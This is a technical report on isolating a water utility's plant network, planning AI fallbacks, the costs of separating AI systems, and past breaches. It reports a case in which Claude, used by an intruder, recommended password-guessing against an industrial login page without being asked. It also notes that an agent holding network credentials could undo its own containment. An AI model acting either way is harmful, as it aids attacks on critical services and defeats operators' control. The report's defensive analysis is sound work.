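ASD's July 2026 CI Fortify guide addresses this problem. When the programme began in October 2025, ASD encouraged operators to prepare to run critical services for three months with vital systems cut off from all other networks. CISA runs a programme of the same name in the US. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA tells operators to assume that, in a conflict, internet, telecoms and vendor connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the plant network. A utility planning on those assumptions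 can't count on reaching a cloud-hosted AI model either.

### Six steps and a staged plan

ASD sets out six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver the critical service.
2. Identify critical customers, such as military sites and lifeline services, and set a delivery target based on their needs, for example a volume of water per day.
3. Group systems by how critical they are and how exposed they are to threats.
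4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including those to vendors, clouds and other utilities, and find the places where it could be cut.
5. Build physical separation and isolation points, which are the places where the operator will cut those connections.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The delivery target in step 2 makes the rest easier. A utility that only has to supply safe water at adequate pressure can do without software that saves electricity. If it tries to preserve all its normal operations, it will find far more systems it can't disconnect.

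ASD says operators must build the isolation points into their vital systems, so they have to do this work before a crisis. An engineer who disconnects a cable during an attack may also cut off the control room's logins. ASD also expects operators to be competing for scarce vendors, incident responders, fuel and chemicals.

The guide illustrates a staged plan with a fictitious electricity transmission company. As the threat grows, the company:

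1. stops remote workers from reaching the plant network;
2. stops staff on its own premises from reaching it remotely;
3. cuts all connections between the plant network and other systems;
4. cuts lower-priority connections to other operators' plant networks;
5. isolates its plant network and vital systems completely.

Disconnecting in stages lets the company give up convenience before it gives up data it uses every day. ASD wants operators to define the trigger for each stage in advance. For example, stolen staff passwords might trigger the first stage, and signs of an intruder in the DMZ might trigger the third. Without agreed triggers, the person on duty has to weigh the disruption that disconnecting will cause against an attack that may not be happening, and may wait too long. Other companies need to know the plan, since cutting a connection can force a neighbouring utility or the grid's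 dispatcher to switch to manual processes.

### Hidden dependencies

The office IT services that a plant relies on fail in different ways once someone cuts the connection. Here are the services on ASD's list, with a typical effect of losing each:

| Shared service | What can happen in the plant after the cut |
|---|---|
| Login directory | Operators can't log in to their workstations |
| Name resolution | Programs can't find the historian, because they know its name but not its address |
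| Address assignment | Computers lose their network addresses when they can't renew them |
| Certificate services | Encrypted connections fail as certificates expire |
| Clock synchronisation | Clocks drift apart, which confuses logs and can block logins |
| Shared storage and virtual machine hosts | Control software stops because its disk or host is on the other side |
| Document storage and backups | Engineers can't get the files they need to rebuild a controller |

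Some of these failures take days or weeks to appear. A Microsoft address server lends each address for eight days by default, so a computer that has just renewed its address will pass a one-hour test but may drop off the network the following week. If two clocks drift apart by four seconds a day, they will differ by five minutes after 75 days, and Microsoft's login system can then start refusing logins under its default settings. An operator that wants to run disconnected for three months should therefore check expiry dates and time limits as well as testing the disconnection itself.

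ASD also warns that testing only one or a few vital systems may miss dependencies. A pumping station might pass its test only because it can still reach a login server at the treatment works. ASD recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems and keeping a secure paper copy of the plan. Staff would not be able to open a plan stored on the office document server while the plant was isolated.

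Licences can cause the same trouble. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises operators to identify recovery procedures that need a licensing server and to test whether critical operations can continue without cloud providers. In 2025, for example, a crippled software system at Collins Aerospace caused weeks of flight cancellations and delays, according to Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*. Waterfall recommends rapid recovery or a manual fallback for critical systems that third parties run. The company sells products that separate networks, but this recommendation would not require them.

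### AI models as dependencies

ASD's list of dependencies doesn't mention AI models, so applying its test to them goes a step beyond the guide. The test is the same as for a login server: if the connection disappears, does the service still meet its delivery target, and for how long? Here is how three cloud-based AI services at the utility might fare:

| AI service | First day without it | After three months | Fallback |
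|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance scheduling | Little changes | New faults develop without warning | Fixed inspection schedule |
| Alarm filtering | Operators see every alarm | Much the same, unless staff adjust the alarm settings | Fixed priorities in the control-room software |
| Demand forecasting | Pumps follow the last forecast | Higher energy costs and less steady tank levels | Last week's demand, corrected for tank levels |

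Maintenance scheduling is the easiest function to do without for a while, although it looks the most important because it protects expensive equipment. If the model gives 30 days' warning of a failure, crews can work from its last list for about a month. After that, they need an inspection schedule that someone has kept up to date.

The alarm filter needs attention first. If a plant produces 1,200 alarms a day and the filter shows operators 120 of them, a dropped connection takes them from one alarm every 12 minutes to one every 72 seconds, in the middle of an emergency. The plant's own software should therefore assign each alarm a fixed priority, and the cloud model should only add to that ranking. If the model receives the alarms first and controls which ones reach the screen, losing it could leave the screen blank.

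Demand forecasting falls in between. Say a town uses 10,000 cubic metres of water a day, the AI forecast is usually within 3%, and a forecast based on last week's figures is usually within 10%. Switching off the AI then raises the usual maximum error from 300 to 1,000 cubic metres a day. A shortfall of that size would empty a tank with 2,000 cubic metres to spare in two days if nobody reacted, but operators can see the level falling and start another pump. Running without the AI wastes some electricity and takes more of the operators' attention, but customers still get their water.

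A second AI provider can't serve as a fallback here, because the same cut disconnects both. An inference server in the utility's office building doesn't help either, because it loses its connection when the utility separates the plant from the office. A data diode may still let plant readings reach that server, but someone would have to phone its advice to the control room.

If the utility decides it can't do without a model, it has to move the model inside the plant boundary. The plant then needs its own copy of the weights, a server with spare parts, a licence that works offline and somebody on site who can restart it. For most uses, a simple fallback makes more sense than maintaining all of this. For example, last week's figures can roughly replace some forecasts.

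The utility may also need to disconnect only the AI, for example because its provider reports a break-in. It makes sense to make this a separate first step in the staged plan. If the model only reads the historian in the DMZ, staff can close its account and block its address without touching the plant. They could do so on weak evidence, because a false alarm would cause little disruption.

### Who controls the isolation?

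An engineer can cut the link between the office and the plant by unplugging a cable or by changing a setting. Changing a setting is faster, especially across dozens of sites, but an intruder may be able to change it back remotely, whereas someone has to be in the room to plug a cable back in.

VLANs separate networks only through switch settings. When several VLANs share a cable, the switches label each message with its VLAN number. Office and plant traffic use the same wires and chips, and one wrong entry in a switch's configuration can join the two networks. ASD says operators should not use VLANs to separate networks in different security domains. Operators who still rely on VLANs as a stopgap should configure each switch by hand instead of letting settings spread automatically, and list which VLANs each link may carry.

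Two other common methods have similar weaknesses. Telecoms companies often carry many customers' traffic over one network and use labels to keep it separate, a technique called MPLS. ASD says MPLS gives no assurance of segregation, so the plant's own router must encrypt the traffic. In software-defined networking, a central program turns a policy such as "no traffic between office and plant" into settings for many devices. An attacker can exploit a mismatch between the policy and the settings, and the dashboard might then show the plant as isolated while one router still forwards traffic.

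With all of these methods, anyone who controls the management plane can apply or remove the isolation. If the utility's network administrator can disconnect the plant from an office laptop, an intruder with that laptop and password can reconnect it. ASD therefore recommends physically separate management networks wherever possible. Firewalls and routers should have management ports that carry only management traffic, and less trusted networks should have no remote access to them.

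The same reasoning applies to AI agents that help run networks, though ASD doesn't discuss them. An agent that can edit firewall rules or VLANs could undo the isolation meant to contain it, either because of an attack or while trying to repair what looks like a fault. It can propose changes to the plant's boundary, but it should not hold the credentials to make them.

Physical disconnection also has drawbacks, since someone has to reach the cable, which may be an hour's drive away at night. A sensible order is to cut the connection in software at once, then send people to disconnect it physically at the most important sites.

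The operator also has to check that the disconnection has worked and stays in place. ASD recommends inspecting routing tables, which determine where network devices send traffic, for paths between vital and other systems. Monitoring tools should also regularly try to connect across the boundary in both directions and alert staff if an attempt succeeds. The utility can add its AI endpoints to the addresses these tests try to reach.

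### When should the AI hand back control?

Isolation removes an AI service all at once, but a model can also drift while it is still connected. CISA and ASD's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* identifies this risk. A good threshold for switching to conventional automation or people is the point where the AI no longer outperforms them.

For the demand forecast, let aᵢ be the actual demand in hour i, fᵢ the AI's forecast and bᵢ the demand in the same hour a week earlier. Over the last n hours, the average errors are

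E(AI) = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − fᵢ|

E(fallback) = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

If the AI's predictions are off by an average of 40 cubic metres an hour and the fallback, last week's figures, is off by 60, the AI is worth keeping. If the AI's average error rises to 70 while the fallback's is 65, the plant should switch to the fallback. Conventional software inside the plant can calculate both errors.

A forecast can be accurate on average and still be dangerously wrong for one hour, so the utility needs two more rules. An operator should review any forecast that differs from last week's figure by more than, say, 30% before the pumps follow it. If no new forecast arrives for two hours, the plant should automatically switch to last week's figures. During a heatwave both forecasts may be poor, and operators then have to work from tank levels.

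Reconnecting the AI should take longer than disconnecting it. If the plant returned to the AI as soon as the AI's error fell, an error hovering around the threshold could switch the pumps between two schedules all day. The AI can keep forecasting in the background until it has done better for a week, and then an operator decides whether to reconnect it.

### Could people run the plant by hand?

When a plant's own control system fails or can't be trusted, the last fallback is for people to operate the equipment themselves. SANS (2026), a cybersecurity training organisation, surveyed 696 practitioners on industrial control security. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of them said their critical processes could fully sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control systems. Another 34% said they were partially capable,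 and 40% didn't know.

The 15% doesn't measure how many operators could meet ASD's three-month target, because an isolated plant keeps its own control system and the survey asked about working without it. The answers are also self-assessments, and *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the survey was sponsored by seven vendors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The 40% who didn't know may be the more useful figure, because they could find out by running a drill.

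SANS separately asked senior security executives what would happen if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. All who answered expected production to continue, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily on manual controls. Hinton points out that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS doesn't give the number of executives, so the results don't prove that executives are overconfident. The drill requirements are better evidence of a weakness, because many programmes don't require the people who would operate the manual controls to take part. The executives said participation was mandatory for office IT security staff in 83% of programmes, but for plant managers and frontline operators in only 58%.

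Running a service by hand for three months takes more staff than running it for two days. For example, a utility might have 30 pumping stations that each need a visit every four hours, with each visit taking half an hour including the drive. That is 15 hours of work every four hours, which requires four people on duty at all times. Eight people working 12-hour shifts can cover 48 hours. Over three months, with each person working 40 hours a week, the utility needs 17 people, plus cover for illness and holidays.

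AI can make this shortage worse. Operators who rarely adjust a pump themselves lose practice, and people hired after the AI arrived may never have learned. If the utility also reduces its crews because the model has made them more productive, it has fewer people to take over as well as less skill among them. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 33% of organisations surveyed use AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages, most often to detect threats and anomalies. If those tools run in the cloud, isolation cuts off access to them just as the remaining staff have more to do. In the same survey, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

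#### Drills

SANS recommends quarterly discussion exercises on industrial incidents, designed with engineers. These exercises take few resources and can reveal that nobody knows who holds the key to a valve house, but they can't show whether the valve still turns. In its version of CI Fortify, CISA calls for practical rehearsal. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) says this includes practising how to replace systems or switch to manual ones in case isolation fails.

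The utility could begin by switching off its AI services for one ordinary shift a month and recording what the operators miss. It could then run a single pumping station by hand on a quiet night, with the automation ready to take over again. It should complete several such exercises before trying ASD's recommended test of all vital systems, because a failed drill, like an attack, can interrupt the water supply.

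Some evidence suggests that preparation helps. Hinton reports that 27% of all respondents expect to restore their most critical facility within a day. Among organisations that test their resilience plans at least yearly and include control systems in their continuity planning, the figure is 46%. These are expectations, not measured recoveries, and organisations that test may also have more money and staff. The 16% of respondents who have never formally tested a plan have little basis for any estimate.

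### Risks and exceptions

ASD names several risks of running in isolation. Systems fall behind on security updates, and the operator has less visibility of what is happening outside. Staff also have to carry data in on USB sticks and other removable media, which may be infected. Plants usually scan such media on a dedicated machine first, but that machine may not be receiving updates either. The utility can reduce the use of removable media by storing firmware, configuration files and manuals inside the plant before isolating it.

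Isolation doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, makes this objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, noting that attackers often get in through trusted connections or stolen credentials long before anyone responds. Cutting the outside link can stop the intruder from sending new commands, but malware already in place may act on its own. ASD's guide partly addresses this by also recommending isolation points within the critical network, so the operator can contain an attack in one section. The operator also needs clean copies of its control software because it may have to rebuild systems while they are isolated.

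ASD accepts that full physical isolation isn't always feasible for organisations that depend on internet-facing services for their core operations or have widely scattered sites. It tells them to strengthen the boundary around whatever must stay connected and to be able to rebuild vital systems quickly. It also advises them to treat any telecoms company's network as potentially hostile and plan for its failure. ASD still wants every operator to work towards running critical services in isolation, and counts each step on the way as an improvement.

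Responding to an industry coalition's recommendations, John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, says operators can't isolate some legacy systems without serious operational problems, and that standards often give no realistic way to improve them (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). These limits are a good reason to map dependencies and set priorities before buying anything, but they do less to justify making new AI services essential, because the utility can still choose how much to depend on them.

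Operators also need a plan for reconnecting, since ASD says they must account for the risks of isolation when they restore the links. After three months, the utility's models will have a gap in their data, crews will have replaced parts, and an intruder may have altered the records outside the plant. The utility should update and check its own systems first, then run each model in the background and compare it with the fallback. It can restore the AI connections last, since the plant will already have run without them.

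## What does separation cost?

Separating AI systems usually slows them only slightly, but it requires a good deal of spending on duplicate servers and staff time. At the water utility, a gateway and a sandbox would add a few seconds to an agent's job. A second copy of a strong model could cost more than $100,000 a year, and staff would have to keep it up to date.

### Gateways, filters and approvals

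Assume the utility's purchasing agent makes 40 tool calls, one after another, through a gateway that adds 50 ms to each. Three of its actions also need a person's approval, which takes 5 minutes each time. These numbers are illustrative, not measured:

- **Gateway:** 40 × 0.05 seconds = 2 seconds
- **Approvals:** 3 × 5 minutes = 15 minutes

The approvals take 450 times as long as the gateway. If the agent can prepare all three actions before carrying out any of them, combining the approvals on one screen could save ten minutes, while removing the gateway would save two seconds.

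A 50 ms gateway delay matters less when the model is busy. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. At one request a second, the median wait for the first token was 38 ms. The gateway would more than double that, to 88 ms, but few people would notice. At 100 requests a second, the wait was 2.6 seconds because requests were queuing. An operator who wants faster answers should check whether the server is overloaded before trying to speed up the gateway.

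A filter that inspects replies can cause a longer wait if it needs the whole reply first. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, give the speed of the hosted Claude Opus 4.8 as 66 tokens a second. At that speed, a planner would look at a blank screen for about six seconds while the filter waited for a complete 400-token answer. Checking 50 tokens at a time cuts the wait to under a second, but the filter may release the first half of a secret before it sees the second. Holding an agent's output until it is complete adds little delay, because a tool can't act on half a command anyway.

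### Sandboxes

Firecracker virtual machines start in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). If each start takes 0.2 seconds, using a fresh machine for each job adds that much to the job, and using one for each of the agent's 40 tool calls adds 8 seconds.

The overhead matters most for very short tasks. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and small virtual machines can add too much overhead to a Python call that runs for 50 ms. Its developers aim for a start-up time below 10 ms by using restrictions built into Linux, but the sandboxed code still runs on the host's kernel. The utility's agent runs for minutes, so it can use a virtual machine for stronger isolation without a noticeable delay.

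Memory is a bigger constraint. Large agent platforms give every agent its own small virtual machine because many customers share each host (*Tide*, 2026). Each machine contains the program that runs the agent, the agent's files and any tools it has started. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested this arrangement on hosts with 8, 12 and 16 GB of memory. Without memory management, only 20–70% of attempts succeeded, because several agents needed a lot of memory at once and the host ran out. A scheduler that limited how many agents ran at once avoided these failures. Those hosts are small, but a larger one will also run out with enough agents, and the operator then has to buy more memory or let some jobs wait.

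### Confidential computing

Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory during processing, can barely reduce a server's output or cut it by more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one H100 in Google's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* covers the newer B200.

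| Hardware | Workload | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral 7B | 15.0% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, various lengths | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues give the two H100 losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed. Those percentages show how much extra hardware would restore the original output. In that test, requests arrived about five times faster than the server could answer them, so the waiting times mostly reflect time spent in the queue. In a second test with a fixed number of simultaneous requests, the median answer took 9–16% longer at nearly every load. The larger model also reached its limit at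 about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity.

Most of the loss on a single B200 comes from how software sends work to the GPU. The CPU sends many small commands for each token, and each takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test with the vLLM server, a step took 4.5 ms normally and 6.8 ms in confidential mode. The step involved about 185 commands, so the added time per command accounts for about 2.2 ms of the 2.3 ms difference. Software that records the step once and replays it as a single command avoids most of this delay. The standard version of SGLang also lost time because confidential mode stopped it from copying results while the GPU computed the next step.

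Encrypting the traffic between GPUs reduces performance, and patches can't remove that loss. It is largest for requests with short answers. On eight B200s, the loss was about 14% for 256-token replies and only a few per cent for 2,048-token replies. A document assistant that reads long records and writes short answers is closer to the 14% case.

Confidential.ai employees wrote the B200 study, so they have a reason to favour low figures, though they also report the poor results. They didn't measure start-up or attestation time. The utility should plan for a loss of about 15% until it has tested its own workload. If its server is idle most of the day, that loss won't require any new hardware.

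### Hosting a model privately

A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the price of an answer depends on how many people share the server. Patil paid $6.98 an hour for the H100, which was half the price of a two-GPU machine. Each request had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for first token |
|---|---|---|
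| 1 | $7.60 | 38 ms |
| 10 | $0.79 | 49 ms |
| 25 | $0.37 | 114 ms |
| 50 | $0.32 | 418 ms |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

An internal assistant may receive far less than one request a second. Assume the utility's staff ask 1,000 questions a day, each with 10,000 tokens of retrieved documents and a 256-token answer. A provider that charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens would bill about $34 a day, or $12,400 a year. One H100 running continuously at Patil's price would cost $61,000 a year. If the utility rents it for only 160 working hours a month, the cost falls to $13,400 a year, close to the provider's bill.

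That comparison makes private hosting look better than it is, because an 8-billion-parameter model is much weaker than what a provider would offer at that price. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model when Peng and colleagues did their study, needs at least four B200s. At the study's price of $16 an hour for all four, running it would cost $140,000 a year around the clock or $31,000 a year during working hours only.

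Published comparisons disagree mainly because they assume different loads. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar et al., 2025) calculates that bought hardware pays for itself in 0.3 to 69.3 months, depending on the model and the provider it replaces. The paper assumes the hardware runs at full capacity for 160 hours a month and leaves out staff and maintenance costs. In its calculations, a $2,000 graphics card running Qwen3-30B in place of GPT-5 pays for itself in 2.5 months, but at a tenth of the assumed load it would take more than two years.

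*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that the same model cost 2 to 26 times less to run on an owned system with eight B300 GPUs than through a cloud API. For one benchmark run, the cost fell from $92.07 to $6.85. Running a benchmark presumably keeps the hardware busy, which an office assistant may not do. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that electricity for short requests to a small model costs a fraction of a cent per million tokens, but that requests with long retrieved documents, like those the utility's assistant handles, were 18 to 88 times less efficient.

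Peng and colleagues compared real bills for one developer's coding agent. The developer used Claude Opus through the provider's API for 28 days, then GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 on the company's own cluster for another 28. The API cost $8,785. Reserving four GPUs for the second period would have cost $10,752, while paying for a 160-hour share would have cost $2,560. The share is cheap only if other people use the GPUs the rest of the time, which strict separation may prevent.

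The API bill would have been about $77,000 without prompt caching, a discount for text that repeats at the start of successive requests. A gateway can accidentally lose this discount, for example by putting the current time at the top of every prompt.

### Three zones, three servers

Splitting a service into zones also prevents the zones from sharing spare capacity. Assume three zones each need 0.4 of a GPU server. In a shared pool they need 1.2 servers, which means buying two. In separate zones, each need rounds up to a whole server, so the utility buys three. For demands u₁, u₂ and so on, the totals are

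pooled = ⌈u₁ + u₂ + … ⌉

separated = ⌈u₁⌉ + ⌈u₂⌉ + …

where the brackets mean rounding up. Spares widen the gap. With one spare server in each pool, the shared design needs three servers and the separated one needs six.

Every zone needs enough GPUs to hold at least one complete copy of the model, as the cost model in *From Hype to ROI* (2026) makes explicit, so giving each zone a smaller server solves the problem only if the model fits on it. For GLM-5.2, one extra four-GPU server costs $140,000 a year at the price above. If the zone can use a model that runs on a $2,000 graphics card, separation adds little to the hardware bill. Choosing a smaller model may therefore save more than redesigning the network.

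### Costs that budgets often leave out

Each zone also needs its own test environment, backups, monitoring and possibly licences. With three zones, the utility has six installations to update, compared with two for a shared service. If an update takes two hours per installation and arrives every two weeks, the separated design takes 312 staff hours a year instead of 104. These figures are assumptions, but the threefold increase applies to any task staff must repeat for each installation.

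A disconnected network adds work to each update, because staff have to check every file, carry it across and test it. The compressed GLM-5.2 is about 465 GB, so moving it over a 1 Gbit/s link takes just over an hour, not counting the checks. A disconnected server can wait longer for a security fix than one on the internet, because strangers can't reach it directly. It still needs the fix eventually, in case an intruder gets in by another route.

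Slow updates leave people with older models. On a general index of model ability, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56, GLM-5.1 scored 40, and GLM-5.2, released about ten weeks after GLM-5.1, scored 51. A team that missed the update to GLM-5.2 would have been 16 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 instead of 5.

A weaker model takes up staff time, which the hosting bill doesn't include. In Peng and colleagues' study, 74.9% of the code changes made with the local models were repairs, compared with 45.9% with Claude, and the typical gap between changes grew from 6 to 13 minutes. With labour included, the shared GPUs still saved 40% of the total cost, while dedicated ones cost 44% more. The study followed one developer, who used different agent software in each period, and the local model was a compressed version. The results therefore don't show how much separation itself would cost another team. Strict controls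 on agents can also leave work for people to finish, as CaMeL's lower task completion shows.

Even a small private server takes staff time to maintain. *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) describes a start-up that moved work accounting for $88–117 of its $325 monthly AI bill to its own machine, which cost $10–30 a month to run. The team found network routing harder than expected, had trouble keeping the server running and added a backup power supply. Two hours of an engineer's time each month could cancel out the saving.

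Delay can cost more than any of the equipment. If the maintenance predictor would save $20,000 a month, a six-month wait for a separate network costs the utility $120,000 in lost savings. The utility is never billed for this loss, so it rarely appears in the security budget.

### When does separation pay for itself?

Let p₀ be the yearly probability of a serious breach without separation, p₁ the probability with it, and L the average loss. A measure that costs C a year pays for itself if

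C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

If separation cuts the annual probability of a loss from 2% to 0.5% and the average loss is $20 million, it avoids an expected loss of 0.015 × $20 million = $300,000 a year. A design that costs $500,000 to build, lasts ten years and needs $200,000 a year to run costs $250,000 a year before interest, which is less than the loss it avoids. If it had to be rebuilt after four years, it would cost $325,000 a year, which is more than the loss it avoids.

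Both the probabilities and the loss are rough estimates. If separation actually cuts the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.125%, the same three-quarters reduction is worth only $75,000. If it cuts the risk from 5% to 1.25%, it is worth $750,000. The utility can't determine the true probabilities from its own history. The chance of ten years without a breach is 82% at a 2% yearly risk and 95% at 0.5%, so ten such years would be very weak evidence that separation worked.

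The average loss is hard to estimate because a few disasters can account for most of it. Suppose 19 of every 20 breaches cost $2 million and the other costs $362 million. The average is $20 million, but someone who studies ten past breaches has a 60% chance of seeing only $2 million breaches. Using $2 million as the average loss in the formula would justify spending $30,000 a year instead of $300,000. Even a correct average counts one loss that closes the company the same as many small losses with the same total, so a utility that couldn't survive the worst case has reason to spend more than the formula's result.

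It is safer to work backwards from the formula. If separation costs $250,000 a year and the loss is $20 million, separation has to cut the yearly probability of that loss by 1.25 percentage points to break even. That is impossible if the starting risk is 1%. The operator can then ask its engineers whether the required cut is believable, which is easier than asking them for an exact probability.

The value of a separate network also depends on which controls come first. If removing excess permissions costs $20,000 a year and cuts the risk from 2% to 0.8%, a separate network that then lowers it to 0.5% adds only $60,000 of protection a year. Crediting the network with the whole drop from 2% would overstate its value fivefold.

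### IBM's breach figures

Many companies take L from IBM's yearly report on breach costs. The 2026 edition, based on Ponemon Institute research that IBM sponsored and analysed, reports an average cost of $4.99 million across 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Using that figure instead of $20 million in the formula reduces the justified spending from $300,000 to about $75,000.

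The sample makes the report a poor source for the other inputs. Every organisation in it had a breach, so it can't be used to estimate the yearly probability of one. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) notes that the breaches involved between 2,590 and 115,380 records, a range that excludes the largest breaches. The average is therefore a poor guide to a rare disaster or to physical damage to a water system.

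About 21% of the organisations reported an incident involving an AI model or application. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) gives these average costs from the full report:

| Type of AI incident | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's replies | $6.07 million |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million |
| Cloud misconfiguration affecting AI | $5.25 million |
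| Compromised connected applications, APIs or plug-ins | $4.37 million |

The 21% represents only about 126 organisations, divided among several incident types, so a few expensive cases could change the ranking. Compromised connections and cloud misconfigurations were the most common causes, at 27% each, and better separation could plausibly reduce both.

Unapproved AI use, which IBM calls shadow AI, was involved in security incidents at 43% of the organisations, up from 20% a year earlier. Breaches that involved it cost $5.39 million on average. The figures don't show why employees used unapproved tools. But if the utility takes a year to provide a safe assistant, some planners will probably paste records into an assistant of their own, and those prompts won't pass through the utility's gateway.

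The report associates identity and encryption products, both of which IBM sells, with lower breach costs. ComplexDiscovery notes that the researchers chose the sample by judgement, estimated costs without using financial records and did not establish causes. The report also associates complex security systems with breaches that cost $208,265 more, which is a reason to be wary of adding zones nobody can manage. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) found similar incident rates for open-source and vendor-supplied AI, so hosting a model privately is no substitute for managing it well.

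### What to pay for first

Some measures are mostly a one-time expense, while others cost money or time every day:

| Measure | Mostly paid once | Recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unneeded access | A few days of work | Regular reviews |
| Gateway | Set-up and moving applications to it | Updates, rule changes, a short delay per call |
| Sandboxes | Preparing the virtual machines | Memory and updates |
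| One-way plant link | Equipment and a new data export | Monitoring and updates to the transfer software |
| Separate model servers | Purchase, if owned | Rent or power, and updates in every zone |
| Confidential computing | Tuning and attestation set-up | Lost output, and new tests after software changes |
| Disconnected network | Cabling and a staging server | Carrying in updates, and working with older models |
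| Human approval | Deciding which actions need it | Staff time for every action |

The best first step is usually to remove access that nobody needs. This closes a path completely, adds no delay and may reduce the number of systems to maintain. The next steps are a login on every endpoint, a private address and a spending limit for each application. IBM's figures give some support for access controls. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper controls, while about 60% of all breached organisations reported having none. Organisations may judge their controls more harshly after an attack, so some of the difference could be hindsight.

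A list of permitted outbound addresses is also cheap, because the utility can enforce it on firewalls it already owns. The fixed pressure limits in the plant's controllers cost little too, while the maintenance predictor's one-way link costs more up front. The utility can put off adding virtual machines until an agent starts running code.

Separate GPU servers should come later, and only where a shared server would connect systems that need to stay apart. Suppose two of the three zones in the example are office services with similar data and exposure, and only the third needs its own server. The two office zones together need 0.8 of a server, so they can share one. The utility then buys two servers, the same number as if it had pooled everything.

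## Does separation work, and when does it do harm?

To judge whether separation is worth the cost, the water utility needs to know how much it reduces the chance of a serious breach. Nobody has measured this well. Past intrusions show how particular barriers held or failed, and recent tests show what AI attackers can get through, but neither gives a reliable percentage.

### What happened at the barrier

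In June 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread through the shipping company Maersk and wiped almost every server that held the company's login directory. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken that office offline before the attack, and Maersk used it to rebuild the directory. This is close to a natural experiment, since the power cut had nothing to do with how well anyone ran the Ghana server. But it involves only one server, which was fully disconnected. A firewall that still let directory traffic through might not have saved it.

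Attackers often cross a boundary through connections it permits. In December 2015, attackers broke into the office networks of Ukrainian electricity distributors, then used stolen passwords to reach the grid controls through the staff's remote connections. They cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within hours by driving to substations and operating the equipment by hand.

A DMZ can fail in the same way. In a 2024 security exercise at a US critical infrastructure organisation, CISA's testers broke into a server in the DMZ, got through a weak firewall into the internal network, and took over the login directory and several sensitive business systems.

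Service can stop even when the separation holds. When ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline's office systems in May 2021, the company found no sign that the attackers had reached its pipeline controls, but it still shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the US for about five days. An operator that can't quickly tell whether attackers have reached its control systems may have to shut down as a precaution.

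The case closest to the utility's own happened in January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes a break-in at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which the industrial security company Dragos investigated. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort through the stolen data. While mapping the internal network, Claude found the login page of a product for managing industrial systems. Without being asked about such systems, Claude classified the page as a high-value target and recommended guessing its password. Two rounds of automated guesses failed, and the attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

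In the Monterrey case, an intruder on the internal network could open the login page, so a single password was the last barrier. The case therefore shouldn't count as a success for segmentation. Many plants have also relied, without planning to, on most criminals not recognising industrial equipment. Monterrey shows that this protection is now weaker, because an attacker with a capable model no longer needs that knowledge.

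### Stuxnet and the air gap

The best-known crossing of a disconnected network is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and that security researchers discovered in 2010. The plant's control network had no internet connection. The attack worked roughly like this:

1. The attackers infected several outside organisations in Iran, probably because people there had business with the plant.
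2. Stuxnet copied itself onto USB sticks and into the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. Someone then carried it into the plant.
3. Inside, copies on the same network updated one another, so the program could work without outside commands.
4. It searched for controllers connected to a particular arrangement of equipment and left others alone.
5. It interfered with the centrifuges while feeding recorded normal readings to the control system.

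Outside analysts estimate that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges. The air gap made the attack far harder, although people often cite Stuxnet as proof that air gaps don't work. The attackers had to learn the plant's exact layout in advance and write every decision into the program, because they couldn't count on steering it once it was inside. They also couldn't control where the infected USB sticks went next. Stuxnet spread to about 100,000 computers, which is how outsiders found it.

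Few attackers could have managed this in 2010. Malware might one day carry a small AI model to make some of those decisions locally, although old plant workstations have little computing power to run one.

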